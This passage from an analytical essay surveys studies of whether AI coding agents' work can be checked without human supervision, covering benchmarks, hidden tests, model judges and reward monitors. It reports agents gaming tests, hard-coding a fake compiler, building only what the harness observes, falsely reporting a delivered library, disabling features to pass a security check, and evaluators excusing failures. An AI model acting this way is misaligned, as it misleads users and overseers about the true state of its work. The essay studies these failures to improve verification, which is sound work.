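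A stall is still better than a false report for someone who comes back in the morning, because the stall shows where to look. But a gate that rejects nearly everything doesn't make long runs possible. All ten false reports came from the strongest of the three models. Deng explains that the weaker two could not write code plausible enough to pass. If that pattern holds for newer models, the quality of the gate will matter more as agents improve.

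### Whether stronger models will remove the limit

The main objection to this argument is that models keep improving. A stronger model could make external checks unnecessary by catching its own mistakes or by making very few.

On TestSuiteBench, the share of mutants that OpenAI's models detected rose within a few months from 37.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 50.1% with GPT-6 Astra. The programs they wrote also improved, failing 7.3% of the reference tests instead of 13.1%. If each model ran its own test suite on its own program, and the suite caught the program's faults as often as it caught mutants, the share of reference tests that failed without the agent noticing would drop from 8.2% to 3.6%. For an application with 679 reference tests, the benchmark's median, that is a drop from about 55 unnoticed failures to about 25. The assumption favours the agents, since their tests may share the misreadings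 that caused the faults, but a reduction of more than half in one generation is large.

More reasoning helps too. When Egashira and colleagues raised Sol's reasoning effort from low to very high, its mutation score rose from 31.3% to 46.5%, and the cost per application rose from $0.45 to $2.40. That is a gain of about six percentage points for each doubling of the cost. The extra cost is small compared with the cost of a programmer's time, so users could afford several more doublings if the gains continued.

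Test-writing also looks like a skill that developers could train models to do well. A program can calculate a mutation score as often as needed, so test-writing has most of the properties that Wei says make a task easy to verify. Luu is puzzled that AI companies haven't trained models to test well, but acknowledges that the issue may soon not matter if agents can write correct code without testing it.

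User reports are mixed. Luu tried to have agents build a strong player for a board game on their own. After he corrected it 15 to 20 times, Claude Fable 5 could work effectively in an unattended loop, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. But Fable 5 had started with the same bad ideas as the older models. Luu has also tried to build loops in which groups of agents improve software by themselves, but none has yet worked well without outside feedback, such as support tickets or occasional human input.

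Willison describes a team for which Fable 5 was the first model that could work with very little supervision. Opus 5.5 could not quite do this. When the team gave GPT-6 Astra a list of security problems to fix, it "made the insecure things secure by turning them off" and disabled every feature of the product. The result would have passed a check that tested only security. Astra had one of the best scores on TestSuiteBench, so a high score on that benchmark does not rule out serious misjudgements about what the user wants.

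The companies with the best models also still check their agents' work. Willison quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who says that Anthropic uses large numbers of tests along with automated code and security reviews, and has Claude test its software with random inputs every day. Cherny says that without these checks, the result can be "a mess that is hard to maintain". This suggests that a single agent's judgement of its own work is not yet enough, even for the people who build the agents. It isn't evidence that agents can't check other agents, since many of these checks use Claude itself.

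Making fewer mistakes per step also doesn't guarantee safer runs, because people give better agents longer tasks. If a new model makes half as many mistakes per step but users run it for twice as many steps, the chance that a run contains a mistake stays about the same. The need for external checks would disappear only if the rate of uncaught mistakes fell faster than runs grew longer.

No published series of results directly measures whether agents can check their own work. TestSuiteBench covers models up to Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, both of which have successors. BOBA-Bench tested the newer Opus 5.5 as a reviewer, but one model's result can't show a trend. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* comes closer by reporting the best and worst of five attempts at tasks of up to 20 hours. The worst attempt matters most to someone who won't look at the result.

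A more decisive test would run each new generation of models on tasks as long as the ones users give them, with hidden tests after every step. Only half of the runs would receive the results. When Cuadron and Gupta did something similar in BOBA-Bench, the feedback raised the share of completed chains. The objection would be right if that gain shrank towards zero over several generations while the tasks grew longer, and the runs without feedback nearly always succeeded. A shrinking gain alone would not be enough, because it could also mean that the models could no longer fix the failures the tests found.

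## Work that passes the check and is still wrong

An external check keeps an agent from approving its own mistakes, but work can pass it and still be wrong. The check may omit something the user wanted or contain a mistake, or the agent may game it.

Suppose a user wants a function that returns the number of days in any month of any year, and writes tests for January, February and April 2023. A function that gives every February 28 days passes, because the tests omit leap years. The user then adds a test that expects 29 days in February 1900. That test is wrong, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. A correct function now fails, while one that ignores the century rule can pass. An agent could also game the tests by hard-coding the expected answers.

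Benchmarks also contain mistaken tests, because many take their tests from pull requests, the changes that programmers propose to a project. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers wrote these tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests can be too strict and may reject a different but correct solution.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Tests can be a fair sample of what a program should do as long as nobody is aiming to pass them. An agent that revises its code until every test passes will keep any code that passes, whether or not it is correct.

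Suppose an agent can't solve a certain task, but one attempt in 1,000 passes the tests anyway. The chance that at least one of n independent attempts passes is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

With the same tests, the chance that at least one wrong program passes is 0.1% for one attempt, about 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. A real agent may produce a false pass sooner, because it sees which tests fail and adjusts its code. If 5% of the agent's attempts were correct, only about one pass in 50 would be false. False passes therefore make up the largest share of passes on tasks that the agent can barely do.

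Longer projects also give tests more to miss. A program with 10 features has 45 pairs of features that could interfere with each other, and one with 100 features has 4,950. If the user writes one test per feature, the tests increase tenfold while the untested pairs increase 110-fold.

Persistence is harmful when a test is mistaken. An agent that stops early may report that its correct function fails the mistaken test for February 1900, but an agent told to continue until every test passes has to break the function. More time also gives an agent more chances to find a way to game a test. A stronger model can find ways to do this that a weaker one would miss, although it needs them less often.

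One defence is to track a second measure that would get worse if someone gamed the first. Joe Ruscio, the host of Heavybit's *The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*, credits this idea to Andy Grove, the former head of Intel.

### Hidden tests of the same requirements

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for long coding tasks, uses hidden tests to catch faulty work that passes the visible ones. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests exercise one feature at a time, and agents can run them as often as they like. The hidden tests use several features together. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. The specification already requires such combinations, so the hidden tests add no new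 demands.

The benchmark's main measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly every combination of model and harness passed almost all the visible tests, but with Claude Code the average gap was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the harness chose which version to improve next.

The gap grew with the size of the program. For every tenfold increase in lines of code, the 90th percentile of the gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where at least one program passed all of its visible tests and none of its hidden ones. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

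The gap did not close when the agents searched longer, and the largest gaps often grew. Stronger models had smaller gaps, as expected if they find the honest solution more often, but even the strongest still had a gap.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad because an agent that tries to make two features work together and fails produces the same gap as one that never tries. The gap is better evidence of how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality than of gaming. Some cases were clearly gaming, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that answered the tests without a real implementation. Desai and colleagues looked directly for gaming on SWE-Marathon and found it in 13.8% of runs.

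### Tested requirements and requested ones

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) compared what agents delivered when tests covered a requirement with what they delivered when only the instructions stated it. The agents had to rebuild an interactive data table from one web framework, React, in another, Angular. The instructions asked for a library of parts that programmers could reuse in their own applications, and ruled out a monolithic demo. Agents could run the original table to see how theirs should behave.

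A suite of 222 tests compared the new table's behavior with the original's. Because a library does nothing visible until an application uses it, the tests ran on a demo application. The application was supposed to use the library, but the tests could not detect whether it did.

GitHub's Copilot agent attempted the task 18 times, nine with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine with GPT-5.5. In six runs it had no access to the tests. In the other twelve it could run the tests and see the names of those that failed, but not read their code. In half of these twelve, the instructions added that the tests were an aid and not the goal. The table leaves out one of the twelve runs because the agent never ran the tests.

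| | No access to the tests | Agent ran the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed, out of 222 | 148–189 | 221–222 |
| Runs where the demo used the library for all four audited functions | 6 of 6 | 4 of 11 |
| Claude runs with a package ready to publish | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude runs where the agent wrote its own unit tests | 3 of 3 | 0 of 6 |

The four audited functions were selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around the table. In the six runs without the tests, the agents delivered real libraries with about a quarter of the behavior missing, and Ma and colleagues had to write the demos themselves. With the tests, the behavior was nearly perfect, but in seven of eleven runs some or all of it existed only in the demo.

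To confirm this, they disabled parts of the libraries and reran the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed, so the library's resizing code had no effect on the demo. The same change in a Claude run broke 12 of the 29. Another GPT-5.5 run contained no library, only a file of 1,758 lines, yet the agent reported that it had delivered "standalone table primitives". A user who trusted that report and the test results would not have noticed that the library was missing.

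Ma and colleagues distinguish this from gaming a flawed check, because the tests were fair and the agents could not read them. The main fault was that no test required the demo to use the library. But one agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests that exploiting such an omission is close to gaming. GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in all five runs in which it used the tests, even when the instructions warned against treating them as the goal. Claude did so in two of six runs, neither of which included the warning.

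This is one task, with three runs for each model and set of instructions, so it can't show how common the problem is. The tests may also have led agents to work on the demo, which the agents without tests never built. The omission would be easy to fix once someone noticed it. A harness could disable the library and reject the work if the tests still passed.

### Tests compared with human judgement

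METR has twice asked people to review changes that agents made to real projects. Its *Research Update* (2025) used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original programmers' hidden tests in 38% of attempts.

METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the changes, including four that had passed, and found none ready to use. The four that passed all lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of them, about a third of the time the original work had taken, so the changes were useful but incomplete. Four changes are too few for a reliable rate, and both projects have stricter standards than most software.

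The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), was larger and used better-qualified reviewers. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real software faults. Five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 wrote the changes, and METR did not tell the maintainers which changes came from AI.

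On average, the share of changes that passed the benchmark's tests was 35 percentage points higher than the share the maintainers would have merged. Some rejections concerned style or project conventions, but in more serious cases the change broke other code or did not fix the reported fault.

The tests seldom rejected valid solutions. The maintainers also reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found a valid solution to only one of those problems, so the tests' main weakness in this sample was accepting invalid solutions.

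The study has two limits that matter for current agents. Its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, and its benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, is dated too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends a different benchmark because this one is increasingly contaminated, meaning models may have seen its problems or solutions in training. Having seen a solution would probably help a model satisfy maintainers as well as pass tests, so contamination doesn't obviously explain the gap between the two.

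Senior SWE-Bench, a later benchmark, shows a similar gap in newer models. It reports a basic solve rate and a "tasteful" one, which also takes account of design preferences and a judge's score for taste. In *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, Ehrenberg (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest basic rate of four models, at 56.8%, but the lowest tasteful rate, at 15.9%. Claude Fable 5 had a lower basic rate, 46.5%, and the highest tasteful rate, 29.1%. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page later listed a best tasteful rate of 34.7% on Senior SWE-Bench.

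### Code that gets harder to change

A program can do everything its user currently wants and still be hard to change later. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this by having agents extend their own code as new requirements arrived. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add other languages, searches by code structure and automatic corrections. The agent doesn't know what later checkpoints will require, starts each one without memory of the earlier ones, and never sees the tests.

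The benchmark measures two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns. Erosion captures how far a program's complexity has collected in a few large functions. Its starting point is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which rises by one with each simple "if". Every function gets a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

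Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have a mass of 20 each, so erosion is 200/400, or 0.5. If the agent adds the next feature to the large function, and it grows to a complexity of 30 and 144 lines, erosion rises to 360/560, or 0.64.

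Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints, partly because the agent repeated nearly identical code for each option.

Whether work passes also depends heavily on the strength of the test suite. GPT-5.5 passed the core tests, which cover behavior that the specification states or shows, at 67% of checkpoints, but it passed all the new tests at only 28% and all the new and old tests at 15%. That 15% was the best result among the 15 models in the study, and no model completed a whole problem.

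For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects. Snorkel AI, which supports the benchmark, has since added newer models to its leaderboard. The newer models in this table ran at very high reasoning effort:

| Code | Checkpoints passed with all tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 473 open-source projects | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Agents in the original study, average | – | 0.68 | 0.44 |
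| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |

GPT-6 Astra's code is less verbose than the average open-source project, but its erosion is well above the human average. Reasoning effort matters a lot. At medium effort, Astra and Opus 5.5 both had erosion of 0.70.

When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 which bad habits to avoid, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, but the share of checkpoints it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the three models tested this way, the instructions led to cleaner code from the start, but in most cases the code still got worse with each checkpoint.

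It is less clear how much this decay harms later work. On average, the last checkpoint cost more than twice as much as the first, perhaps because the code had become harder to extend, but the programs were also larger and the later requests may have been harder. BOBA-Bench's comparison of agents' own code with human code found little difference, but it was too short to rule out damage that takes months to appear.

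HumanLayer, which makes tools for working with coding agents, has reported damage of that kind. Its founder, Horthy, says in *Harness Engineering is not Enough* (2026) that the company stopped reading its agents' code in July 2025. Eventually a fault appeared that the agents could not fix. The site was down, and the engineers had to search through code that nobody had read for three months.

According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy*, the project grew to between 30,000 and 40,000 lines, with four processes that communicated in several ways, and HumanLayer abandoned all of it. The team had left questionable code in place to see whether the agents would recover. That made the test harsh, but it also resembles what happens when nobody reviews the code.

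Horthy blames the way developers train models. The model gets a reward when the tests pass, and nothing lowers the reward if its design makes the next change harder. The problems caused by a bad design may take months to appear. In the Heavybit interview, he quotes Osmani's remark that "maintainability has no fast oracle", meaning that nobody has a quick and reliable check for it.

This explanation fits Wei's argument that slow checks make training harder, but HumanLayer's project is weak evidence about agents today. It used models from 2025, and Horthy sells software that keeps engineers involved in design. He also said in June 2026 that models had not become much better at improving code quality, but the leaderboard shows a clear fall in verbosity. Other companies have taken the same risk. Willison describes a team at StrongDM whose rules forbid people to write or review code. Comparing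 such projects after a year or two would be more informative than either company's experience alone.

### Human baselines

People also write code that passes its tests and disappoints its users, so part of the problem may lie in the tests and the reviewers rather than in the agents. In METR's second study, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had actually merged. They accepted only 68%, which gives a rough estimate of how large that part is.

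The maintainers' rejections of AI-written changes therefore include some disagreement that any programmer would face. When METR adjusted for this, the average gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate shrank from 35 percentage points to 24. Maintainers would still reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

SlopCodeBench found that erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the human open-source projects. Average erosion was about the same in hobby projects as in famous ones, so the agents' higher erosion isn't explained by comparing them with unusually good programmers. Growth rates are harder to compare, because a checkpoint and a sampled change to an open-source project may involve very different amounts of work.

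Neither *SpecBench* nor *Building to the Test* had people do the same tasks under the same conditions for comparison. A programmer with a close deadline and 59 visible tests, the average in *SpecBench*, might also leave combinations of features broken. These studies are stronger evidence that the tests were inadequate than that agents are worse than people at looking beyond them.

METR's comparison is also unfair to the agents in one respect, because they had a single attempt, while programmers usually revise a change after a maintainer comments on it. METR expects that better instructions and feedback could fix many of the problems. But if the feedback has to come from a maintainer, the agent is no longer working unsupervised.

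## Building checks for work that has none

Many tasks come without tests. A harness can still check an agent's work against a vague goal if someone first turns the goal into written requirements and then decides which observations count as meeting them. Both steps lose part of what the user wanted.

### From one sentence to a verdict

In March 2026 Anthropic described a harness that takes these steps automatically. One trial began with a one-sentence request for a 2D game maker with a level editor, an image editor for the game's graphics and a mode for playing the result. A planning agent expanded the sentence into a specification with 16 features. A second agent built the program in stages, and a third graded it. Before each stage, the builder and the grader agreed in writing on what would count as done. For the level editor, they agreed on 27 criteria. The grader then clicked through the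 program as a user would, and sent the stage back if any score fell below a fixed threshold.

The sentence left most of the features open, so the planner had to guess them. The finished program gave newcomers no instruction to create characters before building a level, so it seems no criterion covered whether they could find their way around. The grader also tried only some of what a user might do, and bugs remained in features deeper in the program.

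A single agent given the same one-sentence prompt produced a game maker that looked finished, but its characters didn't respond to the keyboard. The harness produced a playable game at over 20 times the cost. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), two Anthropic employees, say in their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that the harness run took about six hours and cost about $200. The harness's builder had a much longer specification as well as a grader, so this single comparison doesn't show how much the grading contributed.

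### Writing down taste

Prithvi Rajasekaran, who wrote the harness, had first tried the idea on web page design, which has no right answer to test for. Models can't consistently judge whether a design is beautiful, so Rajasekaran wrote four narrower criteria: whether the design forms a coherent whole, whether it shows original choices, whether details such as spacing and contrast are sound, and whether people can use the page. Coherence and originality counted for more because Claude already did well on the other two. A set of scored examples brought the grader's judgement closer to Rajasekaran's own.

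The builder revised each page 5 to 15 times in response to the grader's critiques, which took up to four hours. Later versions were generally better, though Rajasekaran sometimes preferred one from the middle. The criteria also acted as instructions. Pages were better even in the first round, before the builder got any feedback, and the phrase "museum quality" in the criteria made the designs look more alike.

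At first, the grader would find real faults, rate them as unimportant and approve the work. Rajasekaran had to read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrite its instructions several times before the grading was reasonable.

In a later trial, the harness built a music program in about four hours for $124. The grader found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. Claude can't hear, though, so it couldn't judge how the music sounded. According to Prabaker and Wilson, people thought the program was well developed but its music was poor.

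### Why most checks have two qualities out of three

*The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team's paper from June 2026, explains why such compromises are hard to avoid. It judges a check by three qualities. A scalable check is cheap enough to run as often as training requires. A faithful check captures most of what the user wants. A robust check stays accurate on unusual work, and when a model is under pressure to score well. Most existing checks have only two of these:

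| Check | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Yes | No, they cover a thin layer of intent | Relatively |
| Model as judge | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger model can exploit it |
| Expert review | No | Yes | Yes |

Calling a model judge faithful overstates its accuracy. A model can read any written requirement, but the ten reviewers in BOBA-Bench judged code only slightly better than chance.

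The Qwen team built four checks for training its models. Each captures more of the user's intent than the one before, but relies more on open-ended judgement.

### Tests with a filter and a monitor

The team's tests came from past changes to public projects, and many didn't match the instructions. One task's instructions were only "do-while loop", but its tests also required an unrelated operator. Another task's tests required a misspelled message, so a program that spelled it correctly would fail. An agent now inspects each project and discards tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and made little difference on the third.

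A model can still game better tests, so the team added a monitor. It reads the record of each training attempt, including commands, web requests and edits, and lowers the reward for shortcuts such as looking up the original fix. Another agent regularly searches recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team adds recurring ones to the monitor's list.

Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of tasks that the model passed with a shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so anyone comparing the two models by test results alone would have picked the one that used shortcuts far more often.

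The 0.56% figure is probably too low. The same monitor was used to train the model and to count its shortcuts, so the figure leaves out any shortcut the monitor doesn't recognise.

### A judge that operates the page

For web pages, the team gave a model judge a checklist averaging 26 items per task, along with screenshots and source code. Over 671 tasks, the judge ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people. On individual pairs of pages, however, it agreed with people only 34–41% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing if there were no ties.

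The two results are compatible because errors on single pages can cancel out over hundreds of tasks. Such a judge can help a developer choose the better model, but an agent in the middle of a run has to determine whether this page is better than the last one.

Judging from code and screenshots was also easy to exploit. Models in training learned to raise their scores by writing more and more code. The team therefore built a judge that uses the page. One model plans clicks and keystrokes, a browser carries them out and records what happens, and another model scores the recording together with the code. With this judge, the models' pages improved more and their code stayed about the same length.

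The team also used the judge to pick training examples from sets of four attempts. Training on them raised a Qwen model's score from 78 to 84 in a human evaluation. However, the judge plans every action in advance to save money, so it can't investigate if the page does something unexpected.

### Users as the check

Users' judgment is a better measure of what they want than any rubric, but they rarely give scores. The Qwen team inferred users' verdicts from about 125,000 conversations between senior engineers at its company and a coding assistant. A model labelled each user reply as approval, rejection (such as "Revert to the previous version") or neither. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of replies were rejections and 76.6% were neither. Only 3.5% were approvals, since satisfied users usually just move on to the next request.

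The team then trained a model to make approved responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. That model solved 28.1% of tasks on the company's internal coding benchmark, compared with 14.8% for a model trained to imitate all the responses equally. Removing the rejected responses from the imitation data made results worse, apparently because even rejected responses contain a lot of useful work.

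User feedback can't guide an unsupervised run, but it can improve the next model.

### An agent that inspects a whole codebase

When an agent writes a whole project from a description, nobody has tests for every feature. The fourth check is an agent that turns the description into a checklist, examines the code, writes and runs its own tests, and gives an overall score. To check whether its scores were reliable, the Qwen team used 104 tasks based on existing projects and compared the scores with results from those projects' original tests.

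Early versions of the evaluator often read the code without running it. Some repaired the code before grading it, and others excused failures. After the first revision of its instructions, the evaluator picked the best of up to four attempts on 58% of tasks, and three more revisions raised this to 67%. Another revision, with more detailed rules, lowered it to 60%.

Claude Opus 4.7 was the best evaluator of the four models tried, at 70%. But the projects it passed averaged only 0.62 out of 1 on the original tests, so its approval would be a weak reason to let an agent keep building on the code.

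The evaluator was more useful for choosing training data, though only slightly. A small Qwen model scored 11.4 before training, 21.6 after training on about 9,000 randomly chosen solutions, and 23.5 after training on the same number of solutions that the evaluator had passed. It scored 24.8 after training on all 19,000 available solutions, with no evaluator.

### Whether checks must be rebuilt as models improve

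From these experiments, *The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed check stays effective as models improve, so developers must keep rebuilding their checks. The experiments are good evidence that a fixed check can become less effective. When the team trained a model without the monitor, its test results stayed high while its honest results fell sharply late in training. The judges that relied on code and screenshots also became less effective once models learned to write longer code.

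The need for continual rebuilding is less certain. The team compared training with and without a monitor, but didn't compare a monitor that kept changing with a fixed one. A monitor frozen after the first few updates might have done nearly as well. The claim also doesn't fully apply to exact checks. People may have to fix bugs in Lean, but a stronger model doesn't require a new standard of proof.

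Anthropic's experience suggests another reason to rebuild checks. A better model can make a check redundant on old tasks while users start to need it on harder ones. The game maker used Claude Opus 4.5, and the grader found important faults throughout. With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran dropped the stages and had the grader look only at the end of the build. The newer model could do many of the tasks reliably by itself, so the grader was an unnecessary expense on those, but it still helped on the hardest parts.

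### Checks that agents write

If people had to write and maintain a check for every task, they would lose much of the time that delegation saves. Several projects from 2026 have agents do more of this work, but people then need a way to know whether the checks' verdicts are right.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has an agent write a check for each task before anyone has attempted it, without seeing a correct solution. The harness runs each check on work known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting files. If the check crashes or accepts that work, the agent gets one chance to rewrite the check.

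They then compared the checks' verdicts with those of the benchmarks' official checks, after excluding tasks on which the official check was itself unreliable. Their measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of verdicts that agree and p_e is the share that would agree by chance. Missing verdicts counted as wrong. Veritas scored a kappa of 0.79 on customer-service tasks, 0.72 on software fixes, 0.55 on scientific computing and 0.47 on difficult command-line tasks, ahead of seven general-purpose harnesses using the same model. If half of the work were correct, a kappa of 0.79 would mean agreement on about 89% of cases, and 0.47 would mean about 73%.

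Most errors were rejections of correct work. On the command-line tasks, the checks accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The trial run can't catch this kind of error because the harness has incorrect work to test the checks on but no correct solution. In BOBA-Bench, a check that rejected half the correct submissions lost most of its benefit, so an agent held to these checks might gain little on the command-line tasks.

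Another approach is to compare several attempts at the same task. In *VERIHARNESS*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had a model make ten attempts at tasks such as financial reports and spreadsheets, then had the same model check them against the source files. To illustrate, the paper describes two attempts that give a company's revenue as 100 million dollars and one that gives 120 million. In one session, the model resolves the disagreement by finding that the 100 million figure came from a draft. In another, it looks for mistakes that all the attempts share and finds that the currency should be euros.

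Agreement between attempts was weak evidence that an answer was correct. On a benchmark of banking, law and consulting tasks, 34% of the values that all ten Claude Opus 4.8 attempts agreed on were wrong. To check its own verdicts, VeriHarness has a fresh session review the evidence from both investigations and mark whatever remains unsettled. Graders hidden from the model scored the final work. Across five benchmarks, VeriHarness averaged 6.2 points more than a single attempt when using Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 points more when using Opus 4.8.

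VeriHarness still missed many shared mistakes. In about 70% of those cases, it had confirmed a correct intermediate result, but the mistake was in a later step.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a check between the steps of a run. A manager assigns one piece of work, an executor does it, and an auditor in a fresh session inspects the resulting files and screens. The auditor sees the executor's report but must find its own evidence. It isn't allowed to change anything, and if the harness detects a change, the audit can't count towards completion. With Qwen 3.7-Plus in all three roles, the share of tasks completed on WeaveBench, a benchmark of computer work, rose from 51.8% to 80.7%.

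The ban on changes stops the auditor from repairing work before approving it, as some of the Qwen evaluators did, but the auditor can still misjudge the work. The harness also gave each step a fresh session and kept a separate record of progress, so the auditor may explain only part of the improvement. On WeaveBench, the model used 2.3 times as many tokens with the whole system as without it. On a set of command-line tasks, it used 24% fewer tokens with the system and still completed more tasks, perhaps because it wasted less work on mistakes.

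With fixed tests, the person who sets a task often has to specify names and interfaces that a colleague would work out. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) avoids this with a validation agent that writes tests to fit each submitted solution. Its site contrasts a conventional task description of 6,008 characters with a realistic one of 639. Tests written to fit a solution could also repeat its mistakes, so experts write the recipes that the agent follows, and each solution must also pass a set of ordinary tests.

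### What someone has to know first

All of these checks depend on someone's knowledge of good work. Veritas uses a library of 19,603 rules, most taken from requirements that experts had written for finance and law. Without the library, its kappa on customer-service tasks fell from 0.79 to 0.47. People wrote VeriHarness's initial list of common mistakes. A list it learned itself worked even better, but it could learn one only from failures that the benchmarks' graders had already marked. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) notes that people still have to calibrate the grader and check its quality.

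Calibration requires a person who can tell when the grader is wrong. Rajasekaran could do this for web pages by looking at them. Someone who can't tell a good contract from a bad one can't calibrate a grader for contracts, and will learn little from its scores. *The Verification Horizon* points out that even experts often don't know all their expectations until they see work that violates them. So the first rubric for a new kind of work will probably have gaps that people notice only after seeing failures.

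For some work, nobody can judge the result right away. A bug fix that only hides the symptom can pass the same tests as one that removes the cause, and the difference may not show until the fault returns in another form. User feedback arrives too early to help. Half of the conversations the Qwen team studied ended within three rounds and 90% within eight, so they mostly record what the engineers noticed at the time.

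A team can measure an early sign instead of waiting for the later result. For example, it can measure the complexity of the code now instead of how hard the code is to change next year. But someone has to wait for the later result at least once to learn whether the early sign predicts it, and by then the answer may be out of date. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a result that takes six months to appear will come from agents whose time horizon was about a third as long as that of the newest agents by then.

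## How much knowledge work comes with a check

Building a check takes expertise and sometimes months of waiting, so the usefulness of long unsupervised runs depends partly on how much work already has one. The ideal figure would be the share of working time that people spend on tasks whose results software can judge while the work is going on. If tᵢ is the fraction of all working time that task i takes up, and cᵢ is 1 when the task has such a check and 0 when it doesn't, the share is

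t₁c₁ + t₂c₂ + … + tₙcₙ

Nobody appears to have measured how much knowledge work comes with a check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the economy mathematically and includes a "verifiable share" as a variable, but the model doesn't show how large that share is now. In the model, verifying a task costs more when wages are higher or feedback takes longer to arrive, so the share can grow if companies find ways to get feedback sooner.

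### Working time and tasks

Most of the available data count tasks without measuring how long they take, which can be misleading. By one common measure, language models could greatly speed up 44% of massage therapists' tasks, such as writing treatment plans and keeping records. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Estimating time spent on work tasks* that those tasks take up only 16% of a massage therapist's working time.

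They estimated how much time workers spend on each of nearly 18,000 tasks in O\*NET, a US government database that describes each occupation as a list of tasks. They combined workers' reports of how often they do each task with estimates of how long it takes each time, which are based partly on language models' rankings. The t values in the formula therefore exist, at least roughly, but the c values are missing.

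*Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) gives the closest figure for working time. It estimates that 40.2% of US working time goes to tasks that are purely digital, within the reach of current AI and free of professional or legal restrictions. The estimate is based on three language models' classifications of O\*NET tasks by cognitive complexity, physical demands and regulation.

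Much of that 40.2% may have no check. It includes tasks that need "contextual judgment", which Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga define as work where two people may produce different but equally valid results. It also includes procedural tasks, for which someone could write a complete manual, and these should be much easier to check. But the three models often disagreed about which of the two levels a task belonged to. These disagreements made up 47% of their disputes about complexity and affected 18% of all tasks. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga point out that AI can help with both kinds of task, so the disagreements matter little for their purpose, but they greatly affect any estimate of how much work has a check.

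The figure isn't an upper limit either, because it leaves out expert work, some of which, such as writing mathematical proofs, has excellent checks. It also leaves out the 19.6% of working time that Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga consider blocked by professional standards, laws or the need for a morally accountable person.

### The RL Feasibility Index

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) comes closer to estimating the missing c values. For its RL Feasibility Index, a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated how feasible it would be to train AI with reinforcement learning on each of 17,951 O\*NET tasks.

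The model first decided whether a task requires a physical body. If it does, the task gets a score of zero. Of the tasks with valid scores, 43.9% failed at this gate. The model then scored the others from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions:

| Dimension | What a score of 10 means | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result with certainty | 5.2 |
| Simulation | The setting is digital and cheap to copy | 5.6 |
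| Observability | All the relevant information is available digitally | 5.8 |
| Variability | Every instance of the task has the same structure | 4.4 |
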